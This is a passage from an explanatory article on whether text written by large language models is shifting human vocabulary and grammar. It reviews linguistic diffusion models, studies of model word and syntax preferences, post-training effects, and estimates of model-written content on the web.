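# Large language models and change in human language

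## What language change is and why model-written text might cause it

Language change is a lasting shift in the words, sounds or sentence structures that a community uses. English speakers once said "ye go" and "the sun riseth" but now say "you go" and "the sun rises". Every living language changes, and linguists attribute the changes to causes such as contact between dialects, social prestige and schooling. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, researchers have asked whether text written by such programs is another cause. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (a model, for short), a program that composes text by predicting one word after another. Models use some words much more often than people do in comparable text, and "delve" became the best-known example.

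A student might hand in an essay with the sentence "This essay will delve into the causes of the war." If a chatbot wrote the sentence, or added "delve" while polishing the student's draft, that is tool use, and the student's own vocabulary may not have changed. If the student wrote the essay alone, but had read "delve" in so many chatbot replies that the word came to mind unprompted, that is uptake, a change in the student's own language. The student's whole circle may also now say "delve" where it used to say "look into", including friends who have never opened a chatbot, and newcomers may learn the word from them.

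A language is a set of conventions that a community shares, so it changes only when a whole circle of people adopts a new usage. A sentence pasted from a chatbot or one person's new habit leaves the conventions as they were. If every chatbot shut down tomorrow, "delve" would disappear from pasted essays at once, and a student who had picked it up might keep using it for a while, but a circle that had adopted it would go on passing it to new members.

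Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* that a word ChatGPT favors can appear in a text without entering the writer's own vocabulary. Han (2026) likewise holds in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* that written data alone cannot separate a machine's help from a change in the human writer. Nobody can paste a sentence into unscripted speech, but even there, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) call it an open question in *Model Misalignment and Language Change* whether a rise in such words is natural language change or a new kind of shift driven by exposure to AI.

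### Innovation and propagation

In a book reviewed in Times Higher Education's *Botanical guide to the production of speech* (2001), the linguist William Croft started from the observation that "languages don't change, people change language through their actions". He divided the process into innovation, when somebody produces a new variant (one of several ways of saying the same thing), and propagation, when that variant spreads to other people. Croft traces innovation to ordinary talk, where speakers word the same experience differently from one telling to the next, and listeners sometimes connect a construction with a meaning the speaker didn't intend. On the traditional account, propagation works through social value, meaning that people repeat some variants more than others because of who uses them and what using them signals.

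Chatbots are mainly relevant to propagation, the spread of a form through a community. "Delve", for example, is a very old English verb, but a model could increase how often it is used relative to alternatives such as "examine" and "look into".

Most innovations in a language never spread, and those that do spread slowly. In *How individuals change language*, Blythe and Croft (2021) traced definite and indefinite articles (words like "the" and "a") through the recorded history of 52 languages. Articles tend to go through a cycle. Speakers of a language without an article begin to use their word for "that" or "one" where an article would go, the word becomes a distinct article, the article attaches to the noun, and finally it disappears. The median rate was about one step per thousand years, while a successful step took perhaps a hundred years to spread through the community.

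Blythe and Croft used these histories to test an old dispute about who does the changing. Some linguists say children do, by inferring a slightly different grammar from the one their parents hold. Others say that people of every age adjust how often they use each variant. The model in the study covers both. A speaker uses the new variant in a fraction x of the places where it would fit, and after an exchange with somebody else the fraction becomes

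x′ = (1 − ε)x + ετ

where τ is 1 if the speaker has just heard the new variant and 0 if not, and ε is the weight of a single exchange. Setting ε to 1, with one update per generation of 25 years, gives the childhood account in its simplest form. A small ε with many updates gives the lifelong one. The childhood account fitted the recorded changes very poorly, however strong a bias toward the new form Blythe and Croft assumed. Lifelong adjustment did better, especially in social networks where a few people have very many contacts. The result rests on articles alone, but it matters for the student: if only small children could change a language, chatbots that arrived in 2022 would have had almost no time to do it.

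### The S-shaped curve

When linguists plot the share of a new variant against time, they often get an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. *Descriptive adequacy of the S-curve model in diachronic studies of language change* (Nevalainen, 2015) retells the sociolinguist William Labov's explanation of this shape. People pick up a new form from those who already use it, so the pace of change depends on how often users and non-users meet. When 5 percent of people say "delve", about one in ten chance pairings is between a user and a non-user. At 50 percent it is one in two, and when almost everyone says it, such pairings are rare again.

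Much of Nevalainen's evidence comes from a collection of early English letters. "You" replaced "ye" as a subject in under a century, while the ending in "rises" took more than two centuries to replace the one in "riseth". Of fourteen changes that she and Helena Raumolin-Brunberg traced, twelve followed an S-shaped curve to some degree. Other changes reversed. People increasingly used "do" in plain affirmative statements during the sixteenth century, but did so less in the early seventeenth. One explanation is that James I brought to London a Scottish court whose members seldom used it. "You was" spread in the eighteenth century and then declined, probably because grammarians condemned it. Nevalainen quotes the linguist David Denison's judgment that partial curves probably outnumber complete ones. So a rise in the use of "delve" over two or three years does not mean the word will become a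 new norm.

The beginning of a curve can hint at the cause. Ghanbarnejad, Gerlach and colleagues (2014), in *Extracting information from S-curves of language change*, treat adoption as the joint effect of an outside push and of imitation:

dρ/dt = (a + bρ)(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of people who have adopted the new form. The term a is pressure from outside, such as an academy's ruling or the mass media, which acts on everyone from the first day. The term bρ is imitation, which grows as more people adopt the form. Adoption follows a symmetric S-curve if a is zero, while if b is zero it is fastest at the start and then levels off.

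Ghanbarnejad and colleagues fitted the equation to two centuries of printed books. For the German spelling reform of 1996, which replaced "ß" with "ss" in many words, they got a = 0.229 per year and b = 0. At those values, a new spelling goes from 10% to 90% of uses in about ten years. For English "spilled", which has been displacing "spilt" with hardly any outside influence, they got a = 0.001 and b = 0.030, and the same rise takes roughly 130 years.

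A chatbot would count at first as an outside push. It can supply "delve" to everyone at once, before many people have started using the word themselves, so the equation predicts an abrupt start. The equation would fit only loosely, though, because it assumes that the push stays constant and that nobody who adopts a form later abandons it. Developers keep altering their models, and the use of "delve" later fell.

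### Words move faster than sentence patterns

A word can become more common within months. On Twitter in 2014, use of "fleek" and "gainz" rose and leveled off within about a year. Yakura and colleagues found that "pandemic", "vaccine" and "mask" surged in podcasts in 2020 and 2021 and then subsided. Words like these name something new or show that the speaker belongs to a group, and a speaker can start using one without dropping another word.

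Sentence structure usually changes over generations. *A Probabilistic Approach in Historical Linguistics Word Order Change in Infinitival Clauses* (2020), which follows word order from Latin to Old French, quotes the linguist Susan Pintzuk on new forms replacing old ones "over the course of many generations". The change is probably slow because speakers have used the basic patterns of their language in nearly every sentence since childhood, and a new pattern has to displace an old one. Sentence structure is slow to change only in comparison with less basic vocabulary, since most grammatical features change faster, on average, than basic words such as "hand" and "water".

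"Delve" doesn't name anything new, and Yakura and colleagues note that words of its frequency normally change slowly. A jump in its use within eighteen months is therefore hard to attribute to ordinary drift. Most changes in syntax would not have run their course in the four years since ChatGPT's release. If the sentence structure of published prose shifts suddenly, the first explanation to consider is that writers are using language models, and the absence of a similar shift in speech is little evidence that the models aren't changing human language.

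### How a model becomes a source of language

Developers build a model in two main stages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) describes these in outline as next-word prediction followed by adaptation for chat. The first stage begins with a very large collection of text, most of it written by people. For each passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and training adjusts the model's numerical settings so that the word that did come next gets a higher probability. After enough training, the model can extend almost any passage by drawing a word from its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

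Post-training then turns this text-continuing model into an assistant. People rate its answers, and developers adjust the model to make answers like the well-rated ones more probable. Both stages of training change how likely the model is to use particular words, as does the method used to choose each word, so its output does not match the human language it was trained on.

Han describes the consequence using the linguist Salikoko Mufwene's theory. In this theory, the variants used in a community form a pool. Each speaker encounters only part of the pool, through particular people, and builds a personal way of speaking by selecting from that part. Han writes the chance that a speaker in surroundings E encounters the variant f as P(f | E), and the chance when model text is also present as P(f | E, M). Han claims only that the two probabilities can differ systematically.

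As an invented example, suppose people choose "delve" in 2 percent of the places where it would fit, a chatbot chooses it in 20 percent, and a fifth of what the student reads comes from the chatbot. The student then meets "delve" in 5.6 percent of such places, almost three times as often as before. Under Blythe and Croft's updating rule, with no bias for or against the word, the student's own use would drift toward that figure. But real people do have biases. Han insists that human speakers still select which forms they use, and people may use a word less because it has a reputation for sounding like a machine.

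Chatbots, like newspapers and television, reach millions of people, but they might affect language more because they also hold conversations. *From sunblock to softblock* (2026), which studies how new words arise, cites the conclusion that innovations spread more readily through personal contact than through mass media. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that people adjust their wording to a model at about the same rate as they do to another person, though these adjustments may not outlast the conversation.

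Chatbots resemble broadcasters in that a few providers reach a vast number of separate users. ChatGPT passed 100 million users within two months of its release. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network in which one member never gives up a preferred variant. When that member was a hub with many connections, the variant was adopted far more widely than when the member was placed at random, and it reached people who had no direct contact with the hub. The simulation shows that a variant can spread this way, but it doesn't measure how much "delve" has done so.

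### The argument in five premises

Anyone who holds that models are changing human language needs all of these claims:

1. Model text has its own frequencies of words and structures. If chatbots chose "delve" exactly as often as people do, reading them would leave the student's input as it was.
2. People meet a great deal of it. A strong preference that reached the student twice a year would hardly matter.
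3. People take its forms into their unaided language. The student has to say or write "delve" with the chatbot closed.
4. No other cause explains the shift. "Delve" may already have been rising, or lecturers may have spread it. Han suggests a check: when a new version of a model uses a word much more or much less often, human usage should move the same way after a delay, and most where exposure is greatest.
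5. The forms last and spread between people. The student's friends have to pick up "delve" from the student, and the word has to survive any embarrassment about sounding like a chatbot.

Evidence is easiest to get for the frequencies in model text, because researchers can generate as much of it as they like and compare it with human writing. Lasting spread is the hardest to establish, since past changes took decades and ChatGPT is four years old. Even if all five points were established, English would not necessarily have become more uniform. "Delve" could become more common while people still varied as much as before in choosing among "examine", "explore" and "look into". Han treats a loss of variety as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

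## How text from language models differs from human text

Researchers test the first premise, that models use words and structures at different frequencies than people do, by having a model edit or continue texts that people wrote and counting what changes. Both versions cover the same subject, so most of the difference in wording comes from the model.

### Measuring a preference for a word

Yakura and colleagues gathered scientific abstracts, company emails, school essays, news descriptions and Wikipedia articles. They asked several of OpenAI's GPT models to polish each text, improve it, or rephrase it for clarity. For each word, they compared the odds of it appearing (the probability that it appears divided by the probability that it doesn't) before and after the edit.

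Suppose that "delve" makes up 20 of every million words in the original texts and 200 of every million in the edited ones. The odds are 20 to 999,980 before the edit and 200 to 999,800 after it, a ratio of almost exactly ten. The natural logarithm of ten is 2.30, and this number is the log-odds ratio:

LOR = ln[p_model / (1 − p_model)] − ln[p_human / (1 − p_human)]

A word that the model leaves as common as before scores 0. A word that becomes ten times rarer scores −2.30.

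Yakura and colleagues count the documents that contain a word, so a text that repeats "delve" five times counts the same as one that uses it once. They also add one to each count, because a word missing from all the originals would otherwise have odds of zero, whose logarithm is undefined. If 20 of 10,000 abstracts contain "delve" before the edit and 200 after it, the log-odds ratio is 2.28.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which GPT version people used most, or with what instructions. The team therefore combined the results for scientific abstracts under 1,000 random weightings of versions, instructions and sources, and took the median as each word's GPT score. "Delve" scored highest, at more than 4, meaning that the edits multiplied its odds by more than fifty. "Underscore", "boast" and "meticulous" scored above 2.5, at least a twelvefold rise in odds.

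A word's log-odds ratio depends on the kind of text as well as on the model. People seldom write "underscore" in school essays, but the models inserted it there too. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) had GPT-3.5 write new abstracts rather than edit existing text. It produced 9,953 abstracts from short summaries of biomedical papers published in 2020. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in these abstracts, compared with about 0.3 times per million in abstracts from PubMed, the database the papers came from.

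### Grammar

Text from language models differs from human text in how often it uses particular sentence structures, as well as particular words. A writer can fairly easily avoid a list of suspicious words, but sentence structure is harder to notice.

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) gave six models about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts and asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. The texts included academic articles, news, fiction, blogs, film scripts and transcripts of speech. They compared each model's continuation with the human author's next 500 words. After removing refusals and unusable answers, they had continuations from all six models for 8,290 texts.

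In each continuation, researchers counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber uses to compare kinds of text. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("The treaty collapsed, leaving both sides exposed") 5.3 times as often as the human authors. It used 2.1 times as many nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction" and "robustness". It used passives that omit the doer ("the bridge was destroyed") about half as often as the human authors. Its style was dense and heavy with nouns, even where the opening 500 words were informal.

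The same models also used words outside their usual genres. "Tapestry" would be unremarkable in a novel, but GPT-4o used it in many kinds of text. The word appeared in 23 percent of GPT-4o's texts, at 155 times the human rate.

A classifier used only the 66 features to identify the author of each text as a person or one of the six models. It was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for guessing, and it mistook only 4.2 percent of model texts for human ones. Most of its errors confused a larger and a smaller version of the same model, so the larger models' style was no closer to people's. Accuracy dropped sharply on a set of scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, so the grammatical patterns in a model's text evidently depend on the genre and the model version.

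Light editing by a model is enough to bring some of these habits into a person's text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with models had half as many pronouns as essays by people, 14 percent more nouns and 33 percent more adjectives. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. When people revised essays themselves, the share of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5 percent.

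Model and human text differ less in genres that are already formal. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more negations and adverbial clauses in model text, and more conjunctions and compounds in human text. But a regression on such features distinguished the two only modestly. Given one text of each kind, it would correctly identify the model text about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

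*Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) analyzed the grammatical constructions of twelve *New York Times* writers. A pair of writers typically differed more from each other than either did from a model, while the models hardly differed among themselves. The study explains this by describing model text as a kind of average of human grammar. On this evidence, a model's sentences fall well within the human range, and a reader would have trouble recognizing any one of them as a model's. But a student who asks a chatbot twelve questions will see much the same grammatical habits each time, and would see more variety by reading twelve journalists.

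### Rare word combinations in newer models

*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that model writing uses a smaller range of words and phrases than human writing. Models also reuse some common phrases heavily. In the study's larger collections, the phrase "one of the most" occurs 2,787 times in the model text and 870 times in the human text.

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, compared text from 14 language models with film subtitles, posts from the question site StackExchange and 2,934 highly graded student essays. Nine of the models were at or near the frontier in the autumn of 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. The models' text came from 120 casual conversations with a simulated user, 45 sessions of fixing bugs in real software and 980 essays on school assignments.

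They counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slow or difficult reading:

- Rare word sequences: pairs of adjacent words that never occur in a large collection of human text.
- Verbs made from nouns, as in "calendar it".
- Inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "this asymmetry bites".
- Reduced object relative clauses, which drop an optional "that": "the book the professor wrote" in place of "the book that the professor wrote".
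- Stacks of three or more nouns, and long distances between grammatically linked words.

All nine frontier and near-frontier models used more rare word sequences and more inanimate subjects than the human writers. Most also had longer distances between grammatically linked words, more noun stacks and more reduced relative clauses in conversation. They used fewer relative clauses that keep the "that", so the increase in reduced relatives comes from dropping the optional word, not from using more relative clauses in general.

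Film subtitles are a rough stand-in for a person's chat messages, and for some features, including verbs made from nouns, Clark and colleagues had human figures only for the essays. They therefore added a test that needs no human text. They used a separate translation program to translate each model sentence into Japanese and back into English, which keeps roughly the same content but changes the wording. If a feature becomes rarer after this, the model had used it where an ordinary alternative existed. Across chat, coding and essays, rare word pairs were more common in the text of almost all the frontier models than in its back-translations, and verbs made from nouns and inanimate subjects usually were too. The differences were smaller in the essays, each of which answered a single request.

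Machine translation flattens any text, so human writing would show some of this drop too. But flattening cannot account for all of it, because text from older and simpler models changed less. Text from Meta's Llama models barely changed under the same treatment. Text from Olmo, an open model available at several stages of training, changed little when the model was in its raw form, more after training to follow instructions, and as much as text from the frontier models after further training to reason at length.

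Language models can repeat word combinations that people rarely use, and readers could pick up new language from them. In one coding session, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a test "was verified red", which contains a word pair absent from the human reference text, and it used such wording four times. Clark and colleagues measured how often difficult features occur, but they did not time readers, so their result does not show how hard the text was to read.

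### Where the preferences come from

Language models learn mostly from writing, much of it edited, such as web pages, articles and books, and only a little from unscripted speech. A chatbot's replies therefore tend to be closer to an article than to a conversation, and some of the differences between them and everyday speech would also appear in any formal writer's work.

Training text explains only part of the profile. Reinhart and colleagues tested Llama 3 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and versions that had also gone through post-training. The base models used most grammatical features at close to human rates. The post-trained versions differed from human rates in much the same ways as GPT-4o, and they overused words of their own, such as "palpable" and "unease".

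Juzek and Ward identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that GPT-3.5 overused and that had recently spiked in scientific abstracts for no obvious reason. Most were far more common in GPT-3.5's abstracts than in the collections of writing they checked, which included Wikipedia, news and scientific abstracts. The exceptions included "boasts", which was more common in the news, and "surpasses", which was more common in one set of scientific abstracts. These results make it unlikely that GPT-3.5 simply reproduced the word frequencies in its training data, but this can't be ruled out because OpenAI has not published that data.

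They then measured how predictable human and GPT-3.5 abstracts were to two versions of Llama 2, using a score that is lower when the text is easier to predict. The base model's scores were almost the same, at 1.616 for human abstracts and 1.633 for GPT-3.5's. The post-trained version's scores were 1.051 for human abstracts and 0.886 for GPT-3.5's. Post-training at one company had thus made its model better at predicting text from another company's chatbot. The test could not show that the 21 words were responsible, since GPT-3.5's abstracts differ from human ones in other ways.

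*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared Llama 3.2 Base with its post-trained counterpart by having each continue the first halves of about 9,850 abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in the post-trained version's, while the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Of the 814 words that the post-trained version used significantly more than the base version, 813 were also more frequent in its text than in the human originals.

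People's ratings may or may not have caused the overuse of these words, since post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Juzek and Ward first tested this in their 2024 study by showing pairs of abstracts to 201 people in India. The raters had no overall preference for abstracts that contained the 21 words, and they disliked those with "delve" in the opening sentence, perhaps because some already associated the word with chatbots. The test was also flawed, because making a model use "surpasses" in an abstract where it doesn't fit makes the abstract worse.

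The 2025 study generated 500 versions of each abstract and paired versions of similar length that happened to contain many or few of the words post-training had promoted. It excluded every version with one of the notorious words, such as "delve". It recruited 400 raters in countries of the Global South where English is widely used, because developers often hire raters there. After careless participants were excluded, 52.4 percent of the remaining 4,039 ratings favored the version with more of the promoted words. When that version contained "nuanced", only 46.6 percent favored it, which may be the same effect seen with "delve".

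An edge of 52.4 to 47.6 looks too small to matter. Training by reward can enlarge it, however. Clark and colleagues give the relevant formula for a method that rewards good answers while penalizing the model for drifting from its original behavior. If two wordings are equally correct and one earns a reward higher by r, training at its optimum gives

ln(odds after) = ln(odds before) + r/β

where the odds are those of choosing the better-rewarded wording over the other and β is the strength of the pull back toward the original model. As an illustration, a reward that reproduced the raters' edge would put r at ln(52.4/47.6), about 0.1. With β at 0.04, the value in one of Clark and colleagues' experiments, the model's odds of using the favored wording would rise about elevenfold. Developers keep their own settings to themselves, so the real multiplier is unknown, but a slight and consistent taste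 among raters is enough in principle to produce a strong habit.

Human ratings are a much weaker explanation for the dropped "that", since earlier research found that raters tend to reward longer answers. Clark and colleagues suspect the cause is a different part of post-training, in which a program checks whether the model's mathematics or code is correct and nobody judges whether the prose is clear. If longer answers are also penalized, a model scores better by packing more into each word.

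One experiment tested this on Qwen2.5, a small open model, by training it to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. The model was rewarded for a correct sentence, minus a penalty λ for each token (a word or piece of a word), so r in the formula is λ times the number of tokens saved. At λ = 0.1, saving one token should move a model that drops "that" half the time to dropping it about 92 percent of the time. In the experiment, the model chose the shorter wording more often as the penalty grew, and almost always when training did not also pull it toward the original model. It also began to omit "that" in constructions it had not been trained on, such as "so we could follow along". Of four less related choices, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof".

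When Clark and colleagues removed both the length penalty and the pull toward the original model, separate training runs ended with anywhere from 0 to 100 percent short forms. This matters for all such quirks, because a model can develop a strong preference for one wording even when the reward doesn't depend on wording. Which wording it prefers may be down to chance. The evidence for a length penalty in commercial models is still indirect, because nobody outside the companies can observe their models during training.

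### Did raters' regional English produce "delve"?

The best-known word that language models overuse is "delve". In 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested that the models learned it from raters whom companies hire in countries such as Nigeria, where "delve" is supposedly more common in English.

The raters' location is consistent with this explanation, and so, partly, is the 2025 experiment, because 90 percent of its participants lived in Africa and they favored the overused words. But Juzek and Ward did not compare participants from different regions, so people in Britain or the United States might have made the same choices. Their materials also excluded "delve".

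Juzek and Ward also looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which samples many national varieties, and did not find them especially frequent in any one. This is only weak evidence against Hern's suggestion, because most of the samples contain about a million words. In the news-based collection that Juzek and Ward checked, all forms of "delve" together occur about four times per million words, so a national sample might contain only a few examples, and even a doubling in one country could be chance.

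Two other explanations fit the same facts. Nearly all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and raters tend to be young, so they may have preferred words that were on the rise in their generation. Alternatively, the task may be responsible, since a hurried rater skimming an unfamiliar subject may take "intricate" as a sign of quality. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to give the same pairs of texts, with "delve" left in, to raters of different ages and countries, some under time pressure. Several consistent comparisons support post-training as a source of overuse, but the regional explanation is still a conjecture.

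### A profile that changes with each version

If post-training creates these habits, new rounds of it can remove them or replace them with others. Juzek and Ward repeated their 2024 test with GPT-4o mini, a later OpenAI model, working from the same summaries. The figures are uses per million words, and the PubMed column is an average over many years:

| Word | PubMed abstracts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
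|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.3 | 183 | 23 |
| boasts | 0.2 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 163 | 316 |
| garnered | 2.7 | 21 | 173 |
| underscores | 4.9 | 60 | 1,049 |

"Delves" fell to an eighth of its earlier rate, while "underscores" rose seventeenfold. Yakura and colleagues also found a decline in "delve" when the models edited abstracts. Its odds ratio was above 300 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about 100 for GPT-4 Turbo and 40 for GPT-4o. OpenAI may have intervened, or raters may have begun to give lower scores to text that used the word.

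Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, extended the comparison to models released up to December 2025. They took 2,000 abstracts from the months before ChatGPT and had models from the GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude families revise them and write titles. The newer models had dropped both "delve" and "intricate", and some favored "via" and "beyond" in titles. Nearly all the models often used "furthermore", but GPT-5 nano did not. Most used "the" and "of" less than the human authors did, which would fit the noun stacks that Clark and colleagues counted, since "error rate" avoids the "the" and "of" in "the rate of error".

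Grammar also changes between model versions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of features linked to difficult reading, and eight of those differences were clearly larger than the uncertainty. Developers can evidently reduce these features, whether or not they intend to.

Because of this turnover, a fixed list of words is a poor way to detect chatbots' influence. A researcher who looked only for "delve" in 2026 would find little trace of current chatbots, and might conclude that their influence had faded when only their vocabulary had changed. But Han's proposed check relies on this turnover, because it needs changes in preference that happened at known dates.

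The four model families may be growing more alike in how they write. Geng and colleagues trained classifiers to tell which family had revised an abstract. When the models were given a detailed editing instruction, one standard classifier was 78.6 percent accurate for the older models and 63.0 percent for the newer ones, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The other classifiers also did worse on the newer models.

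## How much model-written text people read and use

Chatbots can spread "delve" only among people who often encounter model-written text. Conversations with chatbots are private, but researchers can collect web pages by the million, so most of the evidence on how often people encounter such text concerns the web.

### Model text on the web

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate made for the Pew Research Center. The researchers used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a new snapshot of the web about once a month. They drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 pages in all.

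Pew ran the text of each page through Open Pangram, a small language model that the company Pangram trained to recognize other models' writing. It scores a text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully model-written), and Pew counted every page that scored at least 0.2. A page that a person wrote and a chatbot reworked can therefore count the same as one that a chatbot wrote entirely.

The detector flagged 10 percent of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot. Many pages on the web are older than ChatGPT, and among pages dated after its release, the detector flagged 35 percent. However, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date in their code, and Pew Research Center cautions that these are not a random subset. News stories and blog posts probably carry dates more often than shops' front pages do.

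The share also depends on who runs the site. In the first half of 2026 the detector flagged 9.35 percent of .com pages, 4.59 percent of .org pages, 1.03 percent of .edu pages (mostly American universities) and 0.76 percent of .gov pages (American government bodies). The .gov sample had only 669 pages, of which about five were flagged.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found that by the first half of 2025, up to 35 percent of new websites were model-written or written with a model's help, compared with almost none before ChatGPT. They looked only at new sites, sampling pages for each month from August 2022 to May 2025 from the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages, and always used the oldest copy. They ran Pangram's commercial detector on the longest paragraph of each English page, provided it had at least 100 words.

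The match with Pew's 35 percent is partly a coincidence. Pew's figure covers pages dated between late 2022 and July 2026, including those from 2023, when few people published model text. The share among pages new in 2026 is therefore probably higher. Both studies also used Pangram's detectors, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both results.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. It flags some human pages, and it misses some model-written ones. If p is the true share of model-written pages, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human pages that it wrongly flags, then

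flagged share = s·p + f·(1 − p)

and therefore

p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

Pew's table gives f, the detector's false-alarm rate. In the first half of 2021, the detector flagged 1.09 percent of .com pages. Hardly anyone was publishing model text then, so nearly all of these were false alarms. In early 2026, it flagged 9.35 percent. If the detector catches 90 percent of model-written pages, the true share on .com in early 2026 was (9.35 − 1.09) / (90 − 1.09), or about 9.3 percent. This is close to the flagged share because the false alarms and the misses almost cancel out.

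The 90 percent detection rate is an assumption. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested Open Pangram on English text known to be model-written, mostly from about 2023, and it caught 72 percent at the threshold they used. Correcting with 72 percent instead raises the .com share to 11.6 percent. On .edu, where the detector flagged 0.57 percent of pages in early 2021, the corrected share is about half a percent with either rate. So detector error can't explain the gap between commercial and university sites.

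Pew also ran 62,370 of its pages through Pangram's commercial detector, which agreed with the open one on 96 percent of them. Both detectors label most pages human, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. The commercial detector flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT, which supports the view that the open detector's flags on pages from that period were false alarms.

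The correction assumes that people still write as they did in 2021. If some of them have picked up a chatbot's wording and now use it unaided, a detector may flag their pages too, and the formula will count those pages as model-written. Visokay and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in a trial on part of their data. When they let the false-alarm rate drift from one snapshot to the next, the estimated share of model text at the end of the period ranged from 9 to 22 percent, depending on how much drift they allowed. Their published estimate assumes a single shift in the detectors' error rates, after 2021.

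### Why the estimates differ

Visokay and colleagues published a much higher estimate than Pew's, although they also used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. They analyzed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 2019 to August 2026, added a second detector for pages with English text, and treated flags from before 2022 as false alarms. They estimate that 24 percent of all pages and 33 percent of English-only pages contained model-written or model-edited text in August 2026. The share had been rising by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 a year in the previous two years.

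Most of the difference seems to come from which pages each study counted. Visokay and colleagues included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, after removing menus and other boilerplate, which excludes about four in ten Common Crawl pages. Pew scored whatever text a page had. Model text is about twice as common on pages of 300 words or more as on short ones. Visokay and colleagues estimate that without the length rule, the same detector would flag 13 to 19 percent of English pages, still above Pew's 10 percent. Different thresholds may explain some of the remaining gap.

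The share is higher still among articles alone. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* compares Pew's result with one from Graphite, a search-marketing firm. Graphite found that models had written most of the text in 49.9 percent of new English-language articles in the first quarter of 2026. It left out forums, home pages and category pages, where people have little reason to use a chatbot.

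| Source | What was counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | all English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | pages with 500 characters of text, all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | the same, English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | new English-language sites | early 2025 | up to 35% |
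| Graphite | new English articles | early 2026 | 50% |

These figures are compatible. About a tenth of the English-language web, and between a third and a half of its new articles, now shows signs of having been written or edited with a model.

### Marker words as a gauge

Counting words that models favor would be a cheaper way to track model text than running a detector, and researchers have used shifts in word frequency to estimate the share of scientific abstracts written with models. Pew's counts suggest that this works poorly over several years. Bestvater and colleagues tracked 27 words and phrases, including "delve", "tapestry" and "underscore", along with punctuation, on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The figures are uses per 10,000 words:

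| Half-year | Listed vocabulary | Em dashes | Oxford commas |
|---|---|---|---|
| early 2023 | 11.9 | 5.8 | 34.0 |
| late 2023 | 21.4 | 4.2 | 42.6 |
| early 2024 | 25.7 | 5.3 | 46.3 |
| late 2024 | 23.6 | 4.6 | 44.1 |
| early 2025 | 24.8 | 6.3 | 48.4 |
| late 2025 | 28.2 | 8.6 | 51.1 |
| early 2026 | 26.0 | 11.2 | 55.5 |

The vocabulary more than doubled in frequency within a year and has barely changed since. Em dash use was flat until 2025 and then rose steeply. Over the two years in which use of the vocabulary was flat, the share of .com pages that the detector flagged rose from 3.8 to 9.4 percent. Tracking either marker alone would therefore be misleading, because model text would appear to have stopped spreading in early 2024 if judged by vocabulary, or to have barely existed before 2025 if judged by em dashes.

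The frequency of a marker word on the web depends on three quantities:

F = p·m + (1 − p)·h

Here F is the word's overall frequency, p the share of text that models wrote, m the word's frequency in model text and h its frequency in human text. Suppose that human writers still use the listed words 12 times per 10,000, as in early 2023, and that models wrote 15 percent of new text in early 2024 (an invented figure) and 35 percent in early 2026. To produce Pew's totals, models would have had to use the words about 103 times per 10,000 in 2024 and 52 times in 2026. That decline is plausible, since Geng and colleagues found newer models dropping "delve" and "intricate". But the same totals could arise if human writers had started to avoid these words, and the totals alone can't show which happened.

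The list also combines "delve" with everyday words such as "key" and "significant", so a fall in one can hide a rise in another. The starting point for the doubling is based on few pages, because most pages have no date and hardly any in the snapshots of early 2023 could have been published after November 2022. The doubling may therefore partly reflect a change in which sites were sampled.

### Pages that people read

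A web page can only change the language of people who read it, and most pages have very few readers. To account for this, Visokay and colleagues used PageRank, the score Google built its search engine on. A site scores highly if many other high-scoring sites link to it, and the score can be read as the share of time that someone following links at random would spend there.

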